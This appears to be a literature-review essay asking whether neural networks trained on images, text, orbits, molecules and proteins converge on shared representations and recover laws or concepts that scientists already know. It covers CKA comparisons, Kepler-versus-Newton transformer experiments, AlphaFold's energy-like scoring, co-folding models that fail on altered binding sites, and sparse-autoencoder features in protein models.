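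Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. The original test used 1,024 pictures with captions, so an input's ten nearest neighbours were about 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, a photograph of a car may have a bus as its neighbour because there is no other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million items. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in a language model might be a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it held steady when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead.

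A larger collection makes the test harder for any pair of networks, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. Vision and language models therefore seem to organise fine detail differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models, which do better on reasoning tests than the 2024 models, are not correspondingly more similar to vision models.

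Both critiques depend partly on measurement choices. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the chance level of CKA is highest for layers whose representations vary in many directions. Calibrating the best match over all layers can therefore subtract too much from the scores of larger networks. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration turned a rising trend with size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They consider convergence of the whole layout an open question. They also attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the fact that an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection.

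That explanation reconciles the results, but it doesn't improve the agreement on fine detail. Such detail matters a lot in science because a new concept often separates cases that everyone had grouped together, as the concept of isotopes separated atoms of the same element.

The best evidence for convergence comes from an experiment on the internal directions that change a network's output. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the direction in a network's internal space that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how 23 language models from five families arrange these directions, using a similarity measure called CKA, where 1 is a perfect match. The CKA between models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they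 shuffled the words. Similarity increased with model size only up to about a billion parameters.

They then fitted a rotation between a text-only language model and a model that also processes images, using 1,446 words that excluded the ones they planned to test. They used the rotation to translate the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from the first model's representations to the second's. When they added the result to the second model's representation of a photograph of a dog, its output identified the picture as an elephant. This is stronger evidence than a high similarity score, which could have an uninteresting cause, because a translation that changes an answer in the predicted way must have captured something that the second model uses. However, one would expect the models to agree on concepts like dogs and elephants anyway.

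### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison for 59 models, most of them built for science. Many were interatomic potentials, which predict a structure's energy and internal forces from the positions of its atoms. Others took as input molecules written as text strings listing their atoms and bonds, or proteins represented as amino-acid sequences or three-dimensional structures. The study also included a few general language models.

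Edamadaka and colleagues took structures from two datasets of molecules, two of materials and one of proteins. They ran these through the models and recorded the last internal layer before the output, averaging over atoms where a model represents each atom separately. Their main measure combines the two from the animal example. It works like CKA but counts only pairs of structures that are near neighbours in both models. They mostly used 25 neighbours among 50,000 structures, or 0.05%, a much finer test than the original one for pictures and captions.

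For small molecules, the representations of models that read strings and models that read atomic positions agreed more closely than any previously reported for vision and language models. The strings don't give a molecule's shape, but these molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, which the bonds largely determine, so both kinds of model had nearly the same information. Agreement between protein models that read sequences and those that read structures was almost twice as high as for the best string-and-position pairs on small molecules. Some of that agreement may come from recognising protein families, since related proteins tend to have similar sequences and similar shapes.

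The models of materials also converged as they improved. Models with smaller errors in predicting energy had representations more like that of UMA Medium, the most accurate model in the comparison. Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated how many variables each representation needs. Models with very different designs had similar estimates, about 5 for one set of small molecules and about 10 for the more varied set of materials. A measure of the representations' whole layout ranked pairs of models by similarity in much the same order as the measure of neighbours.

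The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was unlike those of the other accurate models. It was less accurate than one of them on a broader set of molecules, so it may have learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. Training data affected the representations more than model design did. Two models with different designs but the same training data had more similar representations than two models with the same design but different data.

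Some agreement may come from the inputs alone. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026), which compares UMA with another interatomic potential, ORB, warns that both receive the atomic number of every atom. They could therefore group atoms of the same element without having learned any physics.

The most important result for new science comes from tests on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the interatomic potentials had learned from materials, so Edamadaka and colleagues tested them on large molecules from a different dataset. To compare two models' representations, they found each structure's nearest neighbour in one model and checked how near it was in the other. If each model's nearest neighbours are also close in the other, the two representations hold much the same information. On familiar materials, the weaker models' representations differed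 from one another because the models had gone wrong in different ways. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models' representations held much the same information and lacked features needed for accurate predictions. Their exact neighbours matched less well than on materials, but their overall layouts matched better. The representations also grouped by model design, instead of by training data as they had on materials.

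So models can agree because they share a limitation. If several models represent an unusual compound similarly, that similarity gives a chemist little reason to trust them. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models do not yet encode a truly universal structure of matter.

### Human data and human instruments

A more general objection is that networks converge because people made all of their data. Photographs show things of a size that people notice, from angles that people choose, and captions mention what people find worth saying. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures widen the range, but they come from instruments that people designed to measure what they thought was important, based on their theories. Physics also needs different concepts at different scales, and these do not always fit together, so a machine that learned from everything might end up with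 a patchwork of models instead of one model of reality. Huh and colleagues raised a similar worry about the people who build AI systems, who often aim for human-like performance and so may favour human-like representations.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) allows that different models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. It objects to inferring a single underlying reality from that convergence.

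This objection applies most strongly to the results for vision and language, because people wrote the captions for the pictures. It also applies to another of Murphy and Brostow's experiments, in which a rotation linked language models to image classifiers that had never seen text. The classifiers had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people had chosen.

The objection applies less to the scientific models, because an interatomic potential learns from energies and forces rather than from people's opinions about which materials are alike. But those energies come from density functional theory, an approximate way of doing quantum-mechanical calculations, and most of the materials models learned from calculations that used variants of the same approximation. If that approximation is wrong for some class of materials, the models may all learn the same mistake. The strong influence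 of training data also supports the objection. The objection doesn't apply to the theorems, but only because they assume that the learners observe the same world.

For the question of human concepts, though, it hardly matters whether agreement comes from reality or from human data. If networks learn human categories from human data, people will find their representations easier to understand, at least for familiar subjects. But this gives no reason to expect the same for subjects where people have no categories for networks to learn.

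### Agreement among machines and agreement with people

Wentworth treated convergence and human-compatibility as separate claims, and nearly all of these measurements test only convergence. Colour is an exception. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the distances between colours in language models resemble those people perceive, and obtained roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in images. But people can see colours and already have a good sense of which ones are similar.

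For materials, Edamadaka and colleagues compared models with one another, using the most accurate model as the standard rather than a chemist's understanding. Two interatomic potentials could have a perfect similarity score and still group crystals for a reason that no chemist could name. The finding that about ten variables are enough to describe the representations is encouraging, because people can work with that many, but it doesn't show what the variables are. They might be familiar quantities such as density, or combinations of many properties that chemists have never had a reason to combine. To find out, researchers have to look for particular quantities inside a network, and it is easiest to start with a system whose laws physicists already know.

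## Given raw data, do learning systems find the laws that physicists know?

Planetary orbits make a good test because physicists have two descriptions of them. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could use this rule to predict a planet's position, but it did not explain why the orbits are ellipses or apply to anything except orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also applies to falling apples. A network that predicts orbits well might contain either description or neither.

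### A model that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions as a sequence and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

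To find out what these predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer new tasks with only a few examples of each. Many rules fit a few examples, so a learner's answers to new cases show which rules it favours. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the only quantities Newton's laws need to determine the motion. They then trained a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset. If the transformer had organised orbits by these quantities, the copies would have given similar answers for orbits with similar values. Instead, they often gave different answers for nearly identical cases and similar answers for very different ones.

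Vafa and colleagues next had the transformer predict the force of gravity. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the transformer further on forces from about 9,000 systems and tested it on 1,000 others, giving it two known forces from each test system. The known forces make the test fair, because a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit, so the orbit alone does not reveal the planet's mass. With two forces known, the transformer only has to work out how the force changes with distance.

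They then looked for the law behind the transformer's answers by using symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The user chooses the variables and some building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and sine. The program tries combinations and gives better scores to formulas with small errors and few symbols. Suppose the force is 36, 9 and 4 at distances 1, 2 and 3. Both 36/*r*² and 11*r*² − 60*r* + 85 fit perfectly, but at distance 4 the shorter formula gives 2.25 and the longer one gives 21. Choosing the shorter formula depends on the assumption that laws of nature are simple. Much early work on AI in physics relied on this assumption, according to *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026). One symbolic regression program recovered equations that appear in Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

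Vafa and colleagues ran symbolic regression on five samples of the transformer's answers and got five different nonsensical formulas, three of which leave out distance. One makes the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which can never vary by more than a factor of two. They also tested a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its answers recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

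The transformer did not apply Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues describe it as behaving as if it built a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same trained model, whose answer for one planet does not depend on which other planets are in the sample. A simpler reading is that its answers follow no short formula, and the search returned whichever formula fit each sample least badly.

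A related experiment with the board game Othello suggests that a model can predict well without the underlying structure by keeping enough information for its task and losing some of the rest. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained such networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong ones frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

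Models that have read about Newton's law may also fail to find it in data. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. The test was small, covering only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old.

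### Which changes bring the force back?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three choices Vafa and colleagues made in setting up the transformer. One was to divide each position coordinate into 7,000 bins and give each bin its own list of internal values, which started out random. Before training, the values for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system.

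Training only partly fixed this. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that matches a known quantity. The best match for the coordinates in the original transformer had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions badly will have difficulty computing the distances it needs to calculate gravity, so Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers.

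Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers too, but found that bins worked better. With ordinary numbers, small errors build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every size of dataset.

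The network still had not learned Newton's description. When its input included the last 100 positions, a probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network was fitting ellipses, as Kepler had done. When Liu and colleagues then limited the input to the two most recent positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

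A little mechanics explains why. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δ*t*².

The network already has both positions, so it only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can instead fit a curve through all of them, which makes its estimate less sensitive to noise.

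Liu and colleagues do not seem to have supplied the human concept in advance, since their design contains no reference to gravity or the square of a distance. They did add an assumption, which they describe as minimal, that nature follows local rules. Other researchers have supplied far more. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

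Yet the choice of two positions comes from Newton's idea that forces determine acceleration. A physicist who believed, like Aristotle, that force determines speed might have given the network one position. Someone with no theory could try inputs of every length, but would probably choose by accuracy, and the networks that saw more positions predicted better. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have led to Kepler's description. Shalyt and colleagues see a similar pattern across the field, where the most prominent AI systems have moved from explicit formulas towards accurate predictors that offer little understanding.

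The reply also used an easier problem and a different test. Every star in the new orbit data had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network would use a quantity on a new task, while a linear probe shows only that the quantity can be read from the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes are also limited because researchers have to know what to look for.

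The result is still fairly encouraging for expressing AI's findings in human concepts. Ellipses are as much a human concept as forces are, so a network without Newton's description was not necessarily using alien concepts. But both versions of the network predicted orbits, and a design choice determined which description each one held, so scientists cannot infer from good predictions alone which concepts a model contains.

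### Two theories of the same motion

*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether separately trained networks of the same design learn the same theory. It uses two formulations of mechanics that physicists already use, each of which derives a system's motion from a single function. The Hamiltonian is kinetic plus potential energy, *T* + *V*, and the Lagrangian is kinetic minus potential energy, *T* − *V*.

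Hamilton's rule and the Lagrangian rule give the same answer for a weight on a spring. Let *x* be its position and *y* its velocity, in units where *T* = ½*y*² and *V* = ½*x*². Under Hamilton's rule, the acceleration is the slope of *T* + *V* in the *x* direction with its sign reversed, which is −*x*. Under the Lagrangian rule, the acceleration in this case is the slope of *T* − *V* in the *x* direction, −*x*, divided by its curvature in the *y* direction, 1, which is also −*x*.

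Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Each network learned a separate function for each physical system and a single rule that had to work for all of them. The researchers did not specify the functions or the rule in advance. The rule could combine 172 terms, most of them built from the function's slopes and curvatures. The researchers began with the spring and then added a pendulum, a body under gravity, a spring with a weight moving at close to the speed of light, and two invented systems.

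They classified each learned function by finding the mixture of *T* and *V* that fitted it best. If *T* and *V* had the same sign in that mixture, they counted the function as a Hamiltonian, and otherwise as a Lagrangian. With only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned a Hamiltonian. Once they added gravity and the later systems, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian.

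More data helped here because it came from more kinds of system. A network trained only on the spring used 42 significant terms when −*x* alone would have been enough, though most of these terms rose and fell together. As the networks were trained on new systems, they needed fewer terms, because one rule had to work for every system. In one network, the number of significant terms for the spring fell from 20 to 6. More measurements of the same spring would not have ruled out the alternative rules, since they all predict its motion correctly.

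Fu and colleagues in effect favoured the Lagrangian when they chose how to write down the data, which makes the networks' shift to it less of a discovery. Hamilton's rule needs each object's momentum, but they gave the networks velocities. The difference hardly matters for slow objects, but near the speed of light momentum is no longer proportional to velocity. Fu and colleagues admit that their choice of coordinates makes the result unsurprising, though it does not explain why the shift had begun with gravity, where velocity still serves as momentum.

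The classification also could not have revealed a third theory, because it only checked whether two numbers had the same sign or opposite signs. A stricter test measured how well the networks' internal calculations could be converted into those of a known theory. For a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, the fit had an R² of 0.97 for the Lagrangian and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. This is better evidence than the classification that the networks had found something close to the Lagrangian. But all the networks chose from the same 172 terms, which include the ingredients of both human theories, so their agreement is weak evidence about what systems with different designs would find.

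### Counting variables in a video

In all these experiments, people had already chosen to measure positions, velocities or masses. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that the vast majority of methods for finding equations depend on such prior knowledge, and calls identifying the variables the core problem. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) started from video instead.

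Chen and colleagues used videos in which each frame contained 49,152 numbers, but a swinging pendulum can be described with only two, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. They trained a network to compress a pair of frames into a much shorter list of numbers and predict the next pair from it. To estimate how many independent variables the list contained, they treated each list as a point and counted its neighbours within a given distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. Each extra variable doubles this growth factor. A second network then compressed the list to the estimated number of variables.

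The method correctly gave four variables for a rigid double pendulum and six for one with an elastic arm. But Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. The raw estimate for the rigid pendulum was 4.7, according to an announcement of the study that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, and ordinary rounding would have made it five. So even this experiment, which was meant to assume no physics, needed some knowledge of physics to get the count right.

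Chen and colleagues trained another small network to calculate familiar quantities from the new variables. For the rigid double pendulum, it recovered each arm's angle to within about 10 degrees on average, so the variables carried much of the familiar information in an unfamiliar form. One variable might, for instance, mix an angle with a speed, and a second might mix them differently. The two together would determine both the angle and the speed, though neither variable would have a name. IFLScience's *An AI May Have Just Invented Alternative Physics* captioned a plot of the variables with the remark that "we don't know what they represent", which makes the pendulum variables sound stranger than they are.

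This translation was possible because Chen and colleagues could measure the angles and use them as examples. Their nine systems also included a lava lamp and a flame, for which they had no such list of correct variables. They left it to future research to turn the variables found for those systems into physics that people could interpret. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), a later paper co-written by Hod Lipson, one of the original team, still described finding a system's variables as challenging. Until someone works out what the flame's variables measure, scientists can use them to predict the next frame of the video but not to state a law.

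## What can be learned from protein models that predict without explaining?

Physicists could tell whether a network had learned Newton's law because they already knew it, but biologists have no such law to look for in a protein model. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists know which forces are involved, but simulating how even a moderate-sized protein folds takes an impractical amount of computation.

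AlphaFold predicts the final shape without such a simulation. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) tested it on proteins whose structures experimenters had found but not yet published. The median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

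### From a sequence to a structure

AlphaFold starts by searching databases of billions of protein sequences for evolutionary relatives of the target protein. It lines them up in a table called an alignment, with one protein per row and one position in the chain per column. Suppose position 12 usually has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one. If position 80 is positive in most of the relatives where position 12 is negative, the two positions are probably in contact, because evolution has kept the attraction between them. Such patterns are clues about which parts of the chain end up close together. AlphaFold can also use the known structures of a few relatives, called templates.

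The network then builds a second table, in which each entry represents how one pair of amino acids is related in space, with an entry for every pair. It passes information back and forth between the two tables in 48 successive blocks. The designers based some of these calculations on triangles. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 ångströms apart. So the network updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of every triangle that includes the pair.

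Next, AlphaFold turns the table of pairs into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn independently, puts all the pieces at the same point, and moves them apart into a structure. It then feeds the result back through the whole network several times to improve it.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score predicts how well the distances around that amino acid would match an experimental structure. A score above 90 usually means close agreement, and a score above 70 usually means that at least the backbone is right.

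AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without describing how the protein folds. A protein in a cell folds without any information about its evolutionary relatives, but AlphaFold becomes much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures, to produce the structure most likely to appear there. As a result, it can correctly predict the structures of some proteins that fold only around a haem group (the iron-containing molecule that carries oxygen in blood), even though its input omits the haem, which a physical account of the folding would have to include.

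Jumper and colleagues extracted a sequence of 192 intermediate structures from the network. For one bacterial protein, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For a difficult coronavirus protein, the network kept rearranging the pieces through nearly all of its blocks. Animations of these structures show the order of the network's calculations, although they look like a protein folding. The pieces start on top of one another, and the network often breaks the chain as it moves them, whereas a real protein's chain stays intact as it folds. Biologists therefore can't use the sequence to learn how fast a protein folds or why it sometimes misfolds.

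### A score that resembles energy

AlphaFold may still have learned some physics. Most proteins settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, so a program could in principle find that shape by scoring candidates and searching for the best one. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) proposed that AlphaFold had learned how to score shapes in this way and needed the alignment mainly to narrow the search.

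To test this, they took away the alignment and gave AlphaFold decoys, candidate structures of varying quality. They supplied each decoy as a template but hid its amino-acid sequence and most of its side chains. If AlphaFold had learned to assess whether a shape suits a sequence, its confidence should have been higher for better decoys, and it was. For 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each, the average rank correlation between a score based on AlphaFold's confidence and the decoys' true quality was 0.925, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The best specialised program reached 0.831, and the Rosetta software's human-designed energy function reached 0.760.

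Without an alignment or a decoy, AlphaFold predicted the structures of the same proteins badly. Their average similarity to the real structures was 0.408, where 1 is a perfect match. So AlphaFold could recognise a good structure that it could not find by itself, as the hypothesis predicts.

Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" to mean any function that is best near the true structure and tends to get worse further away, not literally thermodynamic free energy. People can read Rosetta's function term by term because people wrote it. AlphaFold's score exists only as the output of the whole network, so the experiment shows that the network contains useful information about physical fit without putting that information into human concepts.

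### Binding sites that should not bind

Newer models, called co-folding models, predict a protein's structure together with the small molecules, or ligands, that bind to it. Many drugs work by binding to a protein. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand correctly in about 81% of cases without being given the binding site, compared with 38% for the previous best method.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether this success depended on the forces between protein and ligand. They used the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Positively charged amino acids in the enzyme hold ATP in place by attracting its strongly negative tail. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, ran four co-folding models on the altered protein, and used physical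 simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

| Change to the 11 amino acids | Probability of staying bound in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All four models found the known site |
| Replaced with glycine, the smallest amino acid | 0.42 | ATP stayed in much the same position |
| Replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0.00 | Two models kept ATP entirely inside the site; the others moved it but stayed biased towards the site |
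| Replaced with amino acids of very different size and polarity | 0.00 | ATP stayed in the original site |

The glycine version is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP still had a good chance of binding in the simulations. The other two versions are much stronger evidence, and in several of those predictions, atoms of the protein and the ligand overlapped.

Memorization of one famous structure cannot fully explain the result. Masters and colleagues repeated the test with a structure that was in none of the models' training data, the enzyme MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. Three of the four models again kept the inhibitor in nearly the same position. They then altered the binding sites in 285 protein–ligand complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. It kept the ligand in place in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly.

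The models did sometimes respond to changes in the ligand. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the molecule partly out of the site. Masters and colleagues also added methyl groups to glucose, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its site after the first methyl group, which they counted as the expected response. But in their own simulations, glucose with one methyl group still had a 0.81 probability of staying bound, so a model can give the expected response for the wrong reason.

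Masters and colleagues think the inputs explain much of the failure. After they changed a few amino acids, a database search would probably still return the same related sequences and templates, so most of the network's input would have been unchanged. Their result is therefore compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's result on AlphaFold's energy-like score. Roney and Ovchinnikov removed the alignment and had an earlier version of AlphaFold compare shapes for natural proteins, whereas Masters and colleagues kept the alignment and made proteins that evolution would never have kept. A network could have learned a rough measure of physical fit and still rely on the alignment when the two conflict.

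### How much physics is in the newer models?

More recent evidence also points to a mixture of physics and memory. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the training cutoffs of four leading models, and concluded that the models largely memorise how ligands sit in their binding sites. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, a 2025 successor to Boltz-1, predicted how much a mutation deforms a protein with limited accuracy, especially when the effect was large, which is a serious weakness for anyone using them to understand disease.

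Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, studied the full range of shapes Boltz-2 can produce. Boltz-2 starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a structure. Hasyim kept the early part of this process, changed some of the later noise and ran the rest again, many thousands of times. He also steered the sampling towards rare shapes, then corrected for the steering to estimate how likely the original model was to produce each shape. Boltz-2 reproduced physically reasonable changes of shape, but it produced shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data too often.

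The models remain very useful despite this. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that searches for new ligands using AlphaFold 2 structures found about as many, and of about the same quality, as searches using experimental structures. But explicit physics still helps. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) analyzes 3,766 artificial proteins designed to bind a target, and finds that physics-based scores helped separate those that bound from those that did not, beyond what the prediction models' own confidence could do.

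In May 2026, the non-profit Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures from ESMC's representations. Biohub reports that ESMFold2 predicts how antibodies attach to their targets more successfully than AlphaFold 3, even without an alignment. Its researchers also used ESMFold2 to design small proteins against five targets important in cancer and immunology, and between 36% and 88% of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory.

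Biohub concludes that the model has learned the rules that govern how proteins work. The laboratory results are strong evidence that it has learned something real about binding, since the designs had little similarity to known sequences. They are weaker evidence that it has learned general rules, because a designer can choose targets and shapes that suit the model, whereas Masters and colleagues deliberately chose cases that did not. ESMFold2 is also not fully independent of AlphaFold, because its training data included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, according to Latent Space's *ESM*, the notes to a podcast with Biohub's head of science.

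### Splitting a representation into features

Researchers can also learn from these models by looking inside them. Much of this work uses protein language models such as ESM-2, an earlier relative of ESMC. Training hides about 15% of the amino acids in each sequence, and the network learns to predict them from the rest. It never receives a structure, but its representations come to contain a lot of information about structure and function.

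A single internal value rarely has a single meaning, because a network can store more properties than it has values. Suppose a network has two values and represents zinc binding as (1, 0), membrane contact as (−0.5, 0.87) and a lack of fixed shape as (−0.5, −0.87). The first value changes with all three properties, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. If an amino acid usually has at most one of these properties, a list of three mostly zero numbers, one for each property, is much easier to read. Membrane contact would then be (0, 1, 0).

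A sparse autoencoder tries to find such a list. In the common form that *PairSAE* (2026) sets out, it turns a representation **x** into a longer list of features **h**, and then tries to recover **x** from them:

**h** = σ(**Ex** + **b**),  **x̂** = **Dh** + **c**.

Here **E**, **D**, **b** and **c** are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ sets negative results to zero. Training makes **x̂** as close as possible to **x** while keeping most features at zero. For instance, the autoencoder for ESMC expands 2,560 internal values into 16,384 features and allows only 64 to be active for any amino acid. Researchers then identify which proteins, and which positions in them, activate each feature most strongly.

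### How many features match known biology?

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer of ESM-2. These features correlated with up to 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites and common structural patterns. Many features therefore corresponded to the same concept, perhaps because each covered a different family of proteins. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that ESM-2 has both general features and features that apply only to particular families.

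A correlation doesn't show that the network uses a feature, so some researchers changed the features and watched what happened. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that artificially activating a feature made ESM-2 generate sequences with zinc fingers, which are small folds held together by a zinc ion. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with laboratory measurements that the autoencoder had not been trained on. The more positions at which a mutation switched off a feature linked to a known function, the more it damaged the protein.

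Researchers have done similar work on Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes features that correspond to a wide range of known biological concepts. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* later found the features more interpretable than Evo 2's raw representations in 42 of 55 comparisons.

One Evo 2 feature seemed to mark prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, an independent benchmark, tested the feature on new genomes. In some it picked out the prophages cleanly, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. The feature scored 0.636 on average, while an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The feature is clearly related to prophages, but "prophage detector"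 describes it only approximately.

The share of features that match known concepts depends heavily on how researchers look for matches. *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models* extracted more than 107,000 features from two models of gene activity and compared them with five large databases. Between 29% and 59% matched a known concept. By contrast, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that agents based on the language model GPT-5 wrote a biological description for every one of ESMC's 16,384 features. The agents assigned 3,096 of them to structural motifs and 2,984 to ligand-binding sites.

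ESMC may still have unfamiliar concepts. A language model asked to describe a feature will nearly always produce a description, and "structural motif" is broad enough to cover a pattern that no biologist has noticed. Mukherjee explains in *Contrastive feature search* that the method used for Evo 2 starts from a known concept and looks for features that respond to it. This is an efficient way to find familiar concepts, but it can't identify new ones.

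### Has an unnamed feature led to a discovery?

There does not yet seem to be a clear case of researchers starting from an unnamed feature and confirming a new biological finding. One of the closest examples is *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, which examined nanobodies (small antibodies) and found features associated with stability at high temperatures. Some features picked out amino acids already known to matter, such as those that form strong bonds between two parts of the chain. Others picked out amino acids that nobody had linked to stability before, which the paper calls candidates.

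Biohub says that its atlas of 6.8 billion proteins has revealed evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life, which existing databases had missed. These links come from similarities between whole representations, so they don't show that a particular feature corresponds to a new concept. The podcast notes say that new features can predict unknown biology, but don't give an example. In MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, Onkar Gujral, who led an MIT study of protein model features, says that biologists might learn more biology than they already know from these models "when the models get a lot more powerful".

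### New biology or artefacts of the tool?

Some of the unnamed features are probably real, because biologists' lists are short compared with what there is to find. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of plants, animals and other complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding each one takes a lot of laboratory work. An autoencoder that recovers many of the listed patterns probably also finds some that are missing from the list. Some features may also match concepts that people have but databases do not record. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), for instance, looks for features that correspond to the local geometry of the protein chain.

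But autoencoders can also produce features that correspond to nothing in biology. The researcher chooses the number of features, and a larger number tends to split one broad concept into several narrow ones. Because training pushes most features to zero, the autoencoder can also merge two properties that nearly always occur together into a single feature. The same pressure can leave gaps in a general feature where a more specific one has taken over, so a feature for enzymes might stay at zero for one family of enzymes. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and it is hard to believe that a feature is a law of biology if it disappears when someone repeats the training with new random starting values.

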